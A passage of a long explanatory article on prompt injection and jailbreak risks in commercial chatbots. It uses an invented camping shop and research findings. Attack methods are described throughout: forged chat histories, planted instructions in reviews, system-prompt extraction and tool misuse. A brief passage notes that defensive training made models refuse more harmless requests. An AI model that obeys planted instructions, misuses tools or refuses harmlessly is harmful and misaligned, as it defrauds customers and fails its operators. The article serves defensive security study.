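# Security risks of adding AI chatbots and AI content filters to commercial products

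## What does a company add to its product when it adds a chatbot and a content filter?

A chatbot in a shop, a help desk or an office program answers people in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many companies have built chatbots on a large language model (LLM), a program that writes replies to the text it receives and that a specialist firm has trained on large amounts of text. Many also add a content filter, or guardrail, which is a separate classifier or model that checks what goes into the chatbot and what comes out. The company thereby gives a program that takes text from anyone access to its help pages, its order records and sometimes its money, and it often relies on other companies to run parts of the system.

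According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2% of businesses surveyed in April and May 2026 reported using AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous year, three times the share of two years earlier. Of those, 28.2% used it for virtual agents or chatbots, or about 5% of all businesses. The equivalent share for businesses with 100 or more employees is about 14%. These figures include chatbots for staff as well as customers, with or without an LLM. The Western Standard reported on a survey for Canada's Privacy Commissioner in which 16% of businesses used AI and 15% of those used it specifically for customer service applications such as chatbots, or a little over 2% of all businesses.

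Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, searched a public archive of web pages for 17 chatbot plugins, which are ready-made add-ons for site owners who are not experts. They found the plugins on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. The count leaves out larger support platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom, so it is too low for chatbots in general. It also includes some sites without a working chatbot. When the team visited 200 of the sites, only 125 had one that worked.

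### One message, there and back

Tarnfield is an invented online shop that sells camping gear. Anyone can post a review under a product. Tarnfield rents a support chatbot from a vendor and has given it two tools, which are functions the model can ask the product to run. One looks up an order and returns the buyer's name, address, items and delivery status. The other pays refunds, and refunds under $200 don't need an employee's approval. The chatbot also drafts answers to emails sent to the shop's help address.

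A customer named Ruth logs in and opens the chat window. She writes that her $180 tent came with a snapped pole, gives the order number and asks for a refund.

The chat window is the vendor's code, which runs in Ruth's browser and sends her message to a server. Most chat windows do this over HTTP, the standard web protocol, which doesn't retain information from one request to the next, so some part of the system has to store the conversation. Kaya and colleagues found three solutions: the server stores the history, the company that runs the model stores it, or the browser stores it and sends it with each new message. Tarnfield's chat window stores it in the browser.

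The plugin a company buys determines whose server receives the message. With some plugins, the site's own server contacts the model provider directly, and the site owner opens an account with the provider and pays for the model's use. With others, including Tarnfield's, the message goes to the vendor, which passes it on to the provider. The vendor also manages the provider account and gives the shop a dashboard for settings and logs, and it charges a periodic fee for the whole service.

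On the vendor's server, the input filter first scores Ruth's message and can block it before it reaches the model. Tarnfield's input filter checks only what the customer types in the chat window, not anything added to the conversation later.

The server combines Ruth's message with other text to form the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes a reply. The context begins with the system prompt, Tarnfield's standing instructions to be polite, talk only about camping gear and refund damaged goods within 30 days. Any earlier messages follow. The server then uses retrieval, which means fetching documents or web text and adding them to the context for the model to draw on. This is needed because the model's training may not include Tarnfield's current returns policy. The vendor's crawler regularly visits the shop's pages, strips out the layout and stores the visible text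 in fragments. When Ruth writes, the server picks the fragments that best match her words. Today it picks the returns policy, the product page for the tent and two reviews from that page, one of which also complains about a pole.

Each piece of text given to the model has a message role, a label that identifies who the text comes from. The usual roles are system, user, assistant (the model's own earlier replies) and tool. The October edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, splits the system role into "system" for OpenAI's own messages and "developer" for messages from the company that builds the application. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's take priority over the developer's, and the developer's take priority over the user's. Tool output and quoted text have no authority by default. The model should treat them as information and ignore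 any instructions they contain, unless OpenAI, the developer or the user has told it to follow them.

The application, not the model, sets the label. A programmer who puts retrieved reviews under the "system" label gives every reviewer the same authority as the shop, regardless of how the provider trained its model to rank the labels.

The model reads Ruth's context and first writes a message to the order-lookup tool with her order number. The vendor's server passes this message to Tarnfield's server, which runs the lookup. The result goes into the context as a new message under the tool role, and the model runs again on the longer text. It then writes a request for $180 to the refund tool. Tarnfield pays, the confirmation goes into the context, and the model runs a third time to write Ruth a friendly reply.

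*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which the model sits between the part of the application that users see and the databases and services behind it, chooses which service to call and fills in the details. On an ordinary web form, Ruth would have typed in her order number and the shop's code would have checked it, but here the database receives a number that the model wrote. The model's only information about Ruth is the text in its context. According to OpenAI, a model reached through its programming interface cannot detect whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. Only Tarnfield's own systems can establish that Ruth is logged in and that the order is hers.

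The output filter checks the reply before it reaches Ruth. TDWI's *What Is Jailbreaking* (2026) rates this kind of check as more robust against new attacks than input filtering, because it examines what the model wrote. The check also delays replies and blocks some harmless ones by mistake. In Tarnfield's arrangement, the filter can still block the final reply, but it is too late to stop the refund, which went out while the model was still working.

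Last, the chat window displays the reply, turning it into formatted text with working links.

### Who runs which part, and where a stranger's text gets in

The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that, in generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. Three companies handle Ruth's conversation, and outsiders can add text in other places besides the chat box.

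| Part of the path | Who is in charge of it at Tarnfield | Outsiders' text that enters here |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Vendor writes the code; the customer's browser runs it | The typed message, and the history that the browser sends with it |
| Input filter | Vendor | None |
| System prompt | Tarnfield writes it; vendor stores it | None, unless someone breaks into the vendor's dashboard |
| Retrieved pages | Tarnfield owns the website; vendor's crawler copies it | Customer reviews |
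| Help-desk email | Tarnfield | Anything that anyone sends to the address |
| Model | Model provider | Public web text that went into its training |
| Order lookup and refund tools | Tarnfield | Whatever customers typed when ordering, such as a delivery note |
| Output filter | Vendor | None |
| Display | Vendor's code in the customer's browser | None directly, but the reply may repeat any of the text above |

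The chat history belongs in the first row because it comes from a machine the visitor controls. It looks like a record of what happened, but a visitor with modest skills can change it before it is sent. Whether the change works depends on whether the server checks the history.

Reviews, emails and delivery notes all bypass Tarnfield's input filter, because they enter after it or by another route. Tarnfield could have the filter check them too, but someone has to think of doing so, and the list of sources differs from site to site. Kaya and colleagues mention contact forms, social media feeds, community wiki pages, guest blog posts and public support threads as other sources of such text.

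The division of labour also determines who can fix each problem. Tarnfield can lower the refund limit or keep the crawler from reading reviews, but it cannot change the role the vendor assigns to a retrieved page. Neither Tarnfield nor the vendor can retrain the provider's model.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

People often confuse "prompt injection" and "jailbreak", two common names for attacks on chatbots. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that makes the model depart from the developer's instructions. A jailbreak is input that makes a model break the safety rules of the company that trained it. The programmer Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection", insisted in the title of a post that the two "are not the same thing" (Willison (2024)). Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt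 injection can occur only when an application joins a developer's trusted prompt and someone else's untrusted text into one input.

Kaya and colleagues reach the same conclusion by counting the parties involved. A jailbreak involves the model provider and a user who wants to get around the provider's safeguards, while prompt injection involves three parties: the provider, the application's developer, and an outsider who works against the developer's intentions.

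A visitor who gets Tarnfield's support chatbot to explain how to make a weapon has jailbroken the model. This breaks the provider's rule, although the shop's name appears in any screenshot. A visitor who talks the chatbot into refunding an undamaged tent has used prompt injection to break one of the shop's own rules. This is direct injection, because the attacker types the instruction into the chat. OpenAI's Model Spec gives an example in which a user tells a car dealer's chatbot to disregard its instructions and sell a car for one dollar (the model should decline). In indirect injection, the attacker hides the instruction in content that the chatbot reads, such as a review, and the person in the chat may be innocent.

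Not everyone distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection in this way. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a note on an earlier edition of NIST's report, Willison complained that the agency had wrongly classified jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection. The report's 2025 edition defines both jailbreaks and direct prompt injection as members of a wider class, "direct prompting attacks", which covers all attacks that a system's main user makes through the chat. Elsewhere it still describes an attacker injecting a jailbreak to override a system prompt, and one message can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

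The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters in practice to a company that buys a chatbot. The provider trains its model to refuse requests for weapons, and a general-purpose content filter can look for such requests too, but neither the provider nor the filter's maker knows Tarnfield's returns policy. A polite request for $180 contains no dangerous words, and whether it is an attack depends on the shop's records. A product can therefore do well in a jailbreak test and still pay refunds to anyone who asks politely. Practitioners also rank prompt injection as the greater risk to applications. In August 2026 the software security foundation OWASP put it first on its list for LLM applications for the third time running, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* points out that recorded incidents are fairly few.

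### What there is to protect, and from whom

Security engineers traditionally protect three things. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read Ruth's address and her order. Integrity means that records, answers and actions stay correct. For example, a refund goes out when the policy allows it, and the chatbot gives the shop's real terms. Availability means that the chatbot and the order system behind it work when customers need them. NIST sorts attacks on generative AI in a similar way, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. It adds a fourth aim, misuse, which covers attempts to make the system produce what its owner has forbidden, including most jailbreaks.

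An anonymous visitor can only send messages. Some visitors want a free LLM and will have a shop's chatbot write code at the shop's expense. Others want to read the system prompt or post a screenshot of the chatbot insulting its owner. Someone with a grudge may want to run up the bill until the service stops, which takes no skill. Of the 37 chatbots that Kaya and colleagues could see on a page but could not get to work, 13 had exhausted their paid quota with OpenAI. The researchers attributed such failures to poor upkeep, but a script that sends messages all night could produce the same result.

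An attacker can influence other customers' conversations with the chatbot by posting a review or sending an email, without ever opening the chat. NIST calls the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will later read "resource control". A competitor might use it to make the chatbot talk customers out of buying a tent. A fraudster might use it to send customers to a false payment page or to obtain the customer data that the chatbot can look up. As long as a malicious review stays in the chatbot's store of fragments, it can affect every customer whose question retrieves it.

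A logged-in customer has passed the check that keeps anonymous visitors away from the tools, and is meant to be able to use the order lookup and the refund tool. Dishonest customers want money that the shop does not owe them, a discount that does not exist, or the address on somebody else's order. Accounts are easy to open, and criminals also steal them, so Tarnfield can tell from a login which account is making a request but very little about the user's intentions.

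An intruder who breaks into a supplier's systems may not need to trick the chatbot with clever wording. Tarnfield's vendor stores conversations for many shops and holds the credentials its servers use to reach their order systems. With access to the vendor's systems, the intruder can copy Ruth's conversation along with thousands of others, rewrite Tarnfield's system prompt, or call the refund tool directly. None of this would pass through either of the filters on Ruth's path.

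## Why can a chatbot be talked out of its instructions?

An LLM receives the developer's instructions, the customer's message and any retrieved documents as a single sequence of text. Labels mark where each part came from, but the model has only learned from examples to give some labels more weight than others. Nothing in the program stops it from acting on the wrong part. Providers have made this rarer through training, but even the best models still occasionally follow a planted instruction.

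### One run of text

The software around the model keeps a conversation as separate messages, each with its role. Before the model runs, a piece of code called a chat template joins them into one sequence. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) prints the template for its test model, in which one pair of markers encloses the user's message, another pair encloses outside data, and a last marker shows where the reply begins. The software then splits the sequence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or markers. The model uses these to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again until the reply is complete.

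Nothing in the way a chatbot generates text separates instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), starts from this point. A chatbot obeys a sentence when an obedient reply is a likely continuation of the text containing that sentence.

Role markers affect which outputs are likely because of how the model is trained. Providers deliberately train models to favour some roles over others. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that ordinary training conversations have the same effect unintentionally. Their replies almost always comply with the system prompt, so the model learns to associate that label with obedience.

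An association of this kind competes with everything else in the text. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally give too much weight to a user's request when it conflicts with a system message that should outrank it. According to Willison's summary, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models don't reliably tell roles apart by their tags and also respond to how a passage is written. A stranger's text can therefore gain influence by sounding official.

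### Ruth's refund, with two versions of a review

When Ruth asks Tarnfield for her refund, the server adds fragments to the context, including a review that also complains about a pole. That review could be harmless or hostile.

In the harmless version, the reviewer says that a pole broke on the second night and adds, "Ask the shop for the aluminium set." The model may pass this on to Ruth as another customer's tip, or leave it out. But the tip is grammatically a command, as is the line in the returns policy that tells customers to send a photo. Ignoring every command in retrieved text would serve customers poorly, so the model has to distinguish advice meant for shoppers from an order meant for the chatbot.

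The hostile version has the same complaint, followed by a sentence instructing the shop's assistant to send customers with broken poles to a refund form at a fraudster's web address. The two contexts match token for token up to that sentence. The new sentence sits between the same markers and is in the same plain English. It also resembles Tarnfield's own instruction about refunds for damaged goods, which the model should follow.

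The chatbot may now either handle the refund under Tarnfield's policy and ignore the stranger's order, or give Ruth the false address. Its training determines how likely it is to give the false address. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same review can fail with one customer and succeed with the next. If it succeeded with Ruth, she would see a friendly message from the shop with a link in it.

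If Ruth were the attacker, she would type her instruction into the chat, where it would carry the user label. This gives direct injection an advantage, because a chatbot is supposed to do most of what its users ask, and she would only have to get it to exceed the developer's limits. She could also read each reply and try again. The reviewer's text should have no authority, and the reviewer cannot see the conversation, but the review can reach many customers.

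Some hostile reviews contain no instructions. Suppose the reviewer falsely writes that Tarnfield replaces broken poles free for life. A model that ignores every instruction in the reviews could still repeat this to Ruth as the shop's policy. Training a model to rank instructions does little to stop it from repeating false claims.

### Why the repair for SQL injection doesn't carry over

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. That year, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro showed that a simple typed request to ignore the earlier prompt could override a developer's instructions. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues extended the attack by hiding instructions in outside data that the model retrieved in normal use. They showed that this indirect form could lead to unauthorised calls to other software and to data leaks. Another 2023 study tested HouYi, an attack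 method that requires no knowledge of an application's inner workings, on 36 real applications and drew an explicit parallel with the injection attacks that web developers already knew.

The best known of these is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose the shop's order page builds a command by pasting in whatever the visitor types as an order number. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can change the command, and the database may return every customer's order.

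Programmers fix this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. The database treats that text only as a value. If a visitor types SQL, the database looks for an order whose number matches that text. David C stresses that this holds whatever the input. The programmer therefore doesn't have to anticipate the attacker's wording.

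An LLM has no such blank. A developer can put a review in a separate message, but the model processes the review and the system prompt in the same way, and either can affect any word of the reply. In David C's example, a recruiter uses an LLM to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. Developers can try to detect such sentences, mark the CV as data or train the model to prefer the recruiter's instructions. David C thinks these methods all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one, and that there is a good chance no fix will ever be as complete as the one for SQL.

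David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority, as Tarnfield's chatbot would if it paid a refund by following instructions in a stranger's email. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with an LLM they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. David C advises them to assume that an attacker may gain the use of any tool the model can call, and to consider doing without an LLM if the business cannot accept the remaining risk. David C also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when few of the websites that relied on SQL had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks before developers adopted better habits.

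The argument shows that an LLM isn't guaranteed to obey the right source, but not how often a well-trained model will fail to. A program that only predicts the next token can still learn very dependable habits. For instance, it will hardly ever answer an English question in Portuguese, although nothing in the program forbids it. People who put their hopes in training expect models to learn to obey the right source in the same way. In July 2026 Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Claude Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes a stronger claim in its headline, but also recalls OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

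Others expect to contain the problem through system design, using ordinary code to restrict what a misled model can do. This is consistent with the NCSC post, which recommends the same approach and cites work by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google and ETH Zurich as an early example. The disagreement is over how far a company can rely on training alone, which depends on what the chatbot can do. One wrong reply in 500 may be tolerable if the chatbot only answers questions about tents, but that rate is much worse if it pays refunds, because attackers have a reason to keep trying.

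### Training a model to rank its instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) saw hope in the comparison with older software. Operating systems became safer when their designers gave programs different levels of privilege, whereas an LLM in effect gave every sentence the highest level. The team, at OpenAI, set out to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system text above user text, and user text above tool output. The model should follow lower-ranked instructions that are consistent with higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish if a user asks, but if the user tells it that it is now a gardening helper, it should ignore this, or refuse if it has no other way to continue.

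The team built two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different ranks. They trained the model to write the poem it would have written for the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they inserted a hostile instruction and trained the model to reply as if that instruction were absent. A second model wrote the hostile instructions for web pages and earned a reward whenever it confused the first model.

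Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack the team had left out of training, including jailbreaks and instructions planted in the output of tools other than the web browser. The trained model also did far better than one that only had the ranking explained in its system prompt, so Tarnfield cannot get the same protection by adding a paragraph to its own prompt. However, the training also made the model refuse more harmless requests in two tests of messages designed to look suspicious.

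*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI project, states the rule exactly. The rule starts with the set of all possible replies and goes through the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool. At each role, it keeps only the replies that also satisfy that role's instructions. If none would be left, it skips those instructions and leaves the set unchanged.

If Tarnfield's prompt limits the chatbot to camping gear and Ruth asks for an answer in French, the chatbot can follow both instructions, so it answers her in French. If a visitor asks for computer code, that conflicts with the prompt, and the chatbot declines the request.

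The rule protects only what someone higher up has written. If Tarnfield's prompt doesn't mention discounts, a visitor's instruction to confirm one doesn't conflict with it. The instructions in the fraudster's refund form may not conflict with the prompt either, in which case the rule alone would let them through. Wallace and colleagues closed this gap by training their model to ignore every instruction that arrives through browsing or tools, and OpenAI's current rules also give such text no authority by default.

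Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against another model that acted as an attacker. For each task, the attacker wrote a conflicting message, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it based on the result, up to a fixed number of tries. A short program then marked GPT-5-Mini's answers, which avoided the errors that LLM judges make. Some tasks only looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as a failure. Across 16 tests, the share of replies that followed the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attack in eight still worked. Ordinary chat quality fell slightly, with GPT-5-Mini's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 71% to 66%.

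How well training works also depends on which conflicts the designers think of. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Nvidia's training sets both lacked cases in which a higher-ranked goal clashes with a lower-ranked one. Training on such cases improved results on four benchmarks with conflicts that were not in the training data.

The hierarchy also depends on how the application is built. Wallace and colleagues assume that only the developer can write system messages. They also warn against building a summarising tool that puts the command and the text to summarise in one message. This common design leaves the model without labels to tell the two apart. The command belongs in the system message and the outside text in a separate one.

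The labels also have to be correct, which *When Context Gets Root* calls a security requirement. Attackers have put fake role markers inside tool output to make a model treat their text as privileged, and a visitor can try the same with a forged chat history.

The assumption that every instruction in tool output is hostile works better for product reviews than for email. Tarnfield's chatbot drafts replies to the help desk's mail, and a refund request in that mail is text from a stranger, but it is also the kind of request the chatbot is there to handle.

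### How often current models give way

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the model and its safety tests. One of the tests is a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers hide instructions in content that the model reads. Schneier (2026) reproduces the results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in a separate test of 129 scenarios in a web browser.

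AI companies differ in how they report a chatbot's resistance to being talked out of its instructions. VentureBeat compared documents from four companies and found that Anthropic used outside benchmarks and its own browser test for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI used an internal evaluation for GPT-5.5. Buyers can't rank two suppliers by comparing results from different tests.

Independent results became easier to find in December 2026, when Gray Swan launched a public tracker that it says it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with Anthropic's models close behind. Models with publicly downloadable weights, which a company can run on its own servers, generally did worse. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the figure for one of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1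 Pro.

| Test of hidden instructions | Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 (Schneier) | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| | Muse Spark, the best model from another company | – | 16.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan tracker, December 2026 (iAfrica, Fakti) | Gemini 4 Argon | – | 2.3% |
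| | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2.5% |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 64.7% |
| | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | – | 94.3% |

For a company like Tarnfield, the gap between 2% and 94% makes the choice of model a security decision. If the vendor switches to a cheaper model, the shop's security risk can change suddenly, even if its prompt and tools stay the same.

The same model can also resist attacks in one setting and be vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical screen with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Newer models do better on the benchmarks above, but a good coding score is weak evidence that a chatbot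 that reads reviews and pays refunds is safe.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a public competition in early 2026 in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 of the strongest models of the day. At least one attack succeeded against every model. To succeed, an attacker had to make the model carry out a harmful action and keep the user from noticing. The fraudster's review must likewise get the false address to Ruth in a reply that looks normal.

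These tests all concern indirect injection. For attacks typed into the chat, SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives results for 15 models. Cisco compared single messages with conversations in which the attacker rephrased refused requests or built up to the goal in small steps. In the longer conversations, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4, from 3.6% to 16.2% against Claude Opus 4.6, and from 18.1% to 73.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. It fell for three small Amazon models. Cisco's attacks included attempts to obtain hate speech, so the figures mix jailbreaks with prompt injection, and all four laboratories behind these models have since released newer ones. Still, a ten-minute argument between a customer and a support chatbot is more like Cisco's long conversations than its single messages.

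A test can also make a model look more secure than it is if the attacks stay the same. Peng and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, with Meta-SecAlign, the strongest earlier training method in their comparison. A fixed set of attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time, down from 99.4% without the defence. The team then trained an attacker model to break the defended model and gave it ten tries at each example. It succeeded on 94.0% of the examples, almost as many as against the undefended model.

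Their own method reduced this to 9.0%. During training, a copy of the original model receives the same text without the planted instruction and scores each token of the reply. These scores remove the weight from words that carry out the planted instruction, while leaving it on words that serve the user. The 9.0% figure is for this particular attacker, and Meta-SecAlign also looked much stronger until the team trained an attacker against it.

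## What can go wrong in the chat window on a website?

A model that ranks its instructions by role depends on the application to label text correctly. Many chat windows on small websites mislabel text or let visitors choose the labels. In the first large study of chatbot plugins (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), Kaya and colleagues found that visitors to thousands of sites could rewrite earlier parts of a conversation, and that most plugins fed customer reviews to the model along with the shop's own text. Security testers found a similar weakness at the rail operator Eurostar, which already had a content filter.

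### How the researchers found and tested the plugins

The team searched the plugin marketplace of WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, and got 116 results. They kept seven after discarding plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, didn't use an LLM, only wrote articles, wouldn't run, or wouldn't adapt to a site's own content. They also used search engines and comparison articles to find ten commercial plugins that work on any website.

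Each plugin leaves a recognisable marker in a page's code. The team searched for these markers in Common Crawl, a public archive that covered 38.3 million domains in August 2024, and found them on 10,417 sites. Most of these sites are small, but 783 ranked among the million most popular on the web. The sites include those of local governments, universities and international airports.

The researchers installed all 17 plugins on their own website, connected them to an OpenAI model and filled the site with product pages from popular shops. They recorded the traffic between the browser and the server, and checked which message role each plugin gave to the pages it retrieved. For plugins that use the site owner's OpenAI account, they could read the role in OpenAI's logs. Most of the commercial plugins hide those logs, so the researchers asked the chatbot which role a product description had come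 under, repeated the question for five products and took the majority answer. This method is weaker because a model can be wrong about its own context, but the researchers say it gave the right role in their tests whenever the model complied.

### Forging the conversation so far

In eight of the plugins, the browser sends the conversation history to the server with every new message, and the server doesn't check that the history is genuine. About 8,000 of the sites in the August 2024 count used one of these eight.

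Tarnfield's chat window works this way, so a dishonest visitor can alter the record before sending it. They might add a fake earlier reply in which the chatbot agreed to help with programming homework, or a system message that raises the refund limit to $2,000. The model doesn't store its earlier replies, so it can't check the record against them. All eight plugins accepted forged chatbot replies, and seven also accepted forged system messages. Tarnfield's real system prompt stays in the context, but a forged one appears alongside it with the same label.

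This undoes much of the provider's training. Kaya and colleagues explain that a forged history changes the label itself by a single token, which puts the model in a situation its training didn't cover.

The researchers randomly picked 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, whose maker invites and pays for security research, and tried to get each chatbot to reveal its system prompt. Simply asking worked on 1% of the sites, forging a system message worked on 56%, and forging a chatbot reply worked on 55%. At least one method worked on 219 sites, or 73%. The researchers couldn't see the real prompts, so they counted a reply as a success if it contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot. Most of the extracted prompts were harmless in themselves, since 76% were small variations on published templates. The plugins' dashboards showed site owners no sign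 of the forged messages.

For more controlled tests, the team built a support chatbot from 35 product pages from a real water bottle seller and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest from 2025. One goal was to make the chatbot write computer code. Another was to make it post a malicious link to a company-wide channel on Slack, a workplace chat program, by misusing a tool that notifies staff when a customer mentions certain topics. The team ran every combination ten times, with the hostile instruction either in a forged chatbot reply or in an ordinary user message. The averages across the 11 models were as follows.

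| System prompt | Writes code: forged reply | Writes code: user message | Misuses tool: forged reply | Misuses tool: user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act as a sales agent | 59% | 10% | 48% | 37% |
| Also refuse unrelated tasks | 38% | 0% | 67% | 38% |
| Also refuse coding by name | 15% | 0% | 71% | 37% |

Forged system messages, which Kaya and colleagues could test only on OpenAI's models, were even more effective at getting code, with success rates of 98% under the loosest prompt and 24% under the strictest. Overall, the team found that forging the history made attacks three to eight times as effective at causing unintended behaviour such as writing code. The advantage was less than two times for the tool, because an ordinary message already worked in more than a third of runs.

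A strict system prompt therefore helps against people who want free programming help, but it did not protect the tool. One likely reason is that a ban on unrelated tasks doesn't cover sending a notification, which is part of the chatbot's job. The researchers conclude that the instructions for each tool need strengthening separately. In April 2025, only about two months after the plugin introduced tools, they found 144 live chatbots that already had them switched on, including 42 with tools that the site's own developers had written.

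The results behind these averages varied widely by provider. Google's models misused the tool in every run even when the instruction came in an ordinary user message, while OpenAI's almost never did. Anthropic's models were better at refusing code than at protecting the tool. All three companies have since released stronger models, so these percentages are a poor guide to a chatbot bought today. But the researchers deliberately kept their attacks simple, and a determined attacker would do better. The lesson about labels should still apply to newer models, because they can't tell who really wrote a message either.

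Ordinary web programming can fix this. The server can keep the conversation history itself, or have the model provider keep it, and accept only the newest message from the browser. Or it can attach a digital signature to each genuine message. The signature is a code that only the server can produce, and it no longer matches if someone changes the message.

The team reported the fault to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved its message handling to the server and adopted stricter prompts that forbid coding, which fixed the fault for about half of the affected sites. The maker of the second most popular plugin kept the fault, saying that some customers' set-ups depend on modifying messages, but the plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forgery. The other makers either didn't answer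 or hadn't acted when the paper went to press. A shop owner can ask the vendor where the chat history is stored and what happens if a visitor changes it.

### Reviews that pass for the shop's own text

The second weakness the study found takes no technical skill to exploit. Fifteen of the 17 plugins have crawlers that copy a site's visible text for the chatbot, and all 15 copied customer reviews and comments too. Only one, which used OpenAI's own retrieval service, gave the copied text the low-ranking "tool" role. Seven inserted the text as system messages, which carry the shop's own authority, four as the chatbot's own words, and three as user messages.

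To see how many shops were exposed, the researchers randomly chose 100 online shops with a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Customers could post reviews or comments on 41 of them, and 36 showed these on product pages. Without posting anything themselves, the researchers picked a real complaint on each of the 36 sites and asked the chatbot why that customer had been unhappy. Thirteen chatbots gave details that appeared only in the review. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some refused to discuss customers. However, the sample covers only one plugin, and an exposed shop has not necessarily been attacked.

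There is little evidence of actual attacks on shops. *Wild Chatbots*, an early poster from the same project by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, mentions one case of poisoning and two sites at risk among the 28 the team examined, but doesn't describe the case. People do plant instructions on web pages, though shop chatbots are only one possible target. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected about 15,300 such instructions from live sites, some hidden in the page's code or shrunk until no reader would notice them.

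Kaya and colleagues tested the attack on their own copy of the water bottle shop. They added a comment to a product page, instructing the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and show the results. A customer then asked about the product. They counted the attack as successful only if the chatbot ran the search and included the rival's links in its reply. With the loosest system prompt, the attack succeeded about 40% of the time when the plugin appended the retrieved text to the system prompt, and 13% of the time when the text arrived under the tool role.

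Appending text to the system prompt was especially risky with the more capable models. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the models fooled most often, in some configurations every time, while several small models ignored the comment completely. The researchers attribute this to better models following system prompts more faithfully, including the parts that a stranger wrote. Upgrading the model could therefore make a chatbot less safe if its plugin makes this mistake.

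A stricter system prompt reduced successful attacks by 20% to 40%. Enclosing the retrieved text in tags that mark it as data helped somewhat, mostly with OpenAI's models. Even with a strict prompt and the correct role, between 5% and 10% of attempts still worked. Models released since then resist hidden instructions much better when the labels are right, but labelling a review does not make it trustworthy. Keeping reviews out of the chatbot's store of text is more reliable, and one of the team's two prototype defences helps site owners find the parts of a page that customers wrote. The drawback is that the chatbot can then no longer use reviews to tell customers what other buyers thought, which they like to ask.

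Neither of the two most popular plugins had done anything to stop attacks through reviews by the time of the paper. Owners would also struggle to diagnose an attack, because only two of the affected plugins show in their dashboards which text the chatbot retrieved. On most sites, an owner who notices a strange answer can see the customer's question but not the review that caused the answer.

### Eurostar's chatbot

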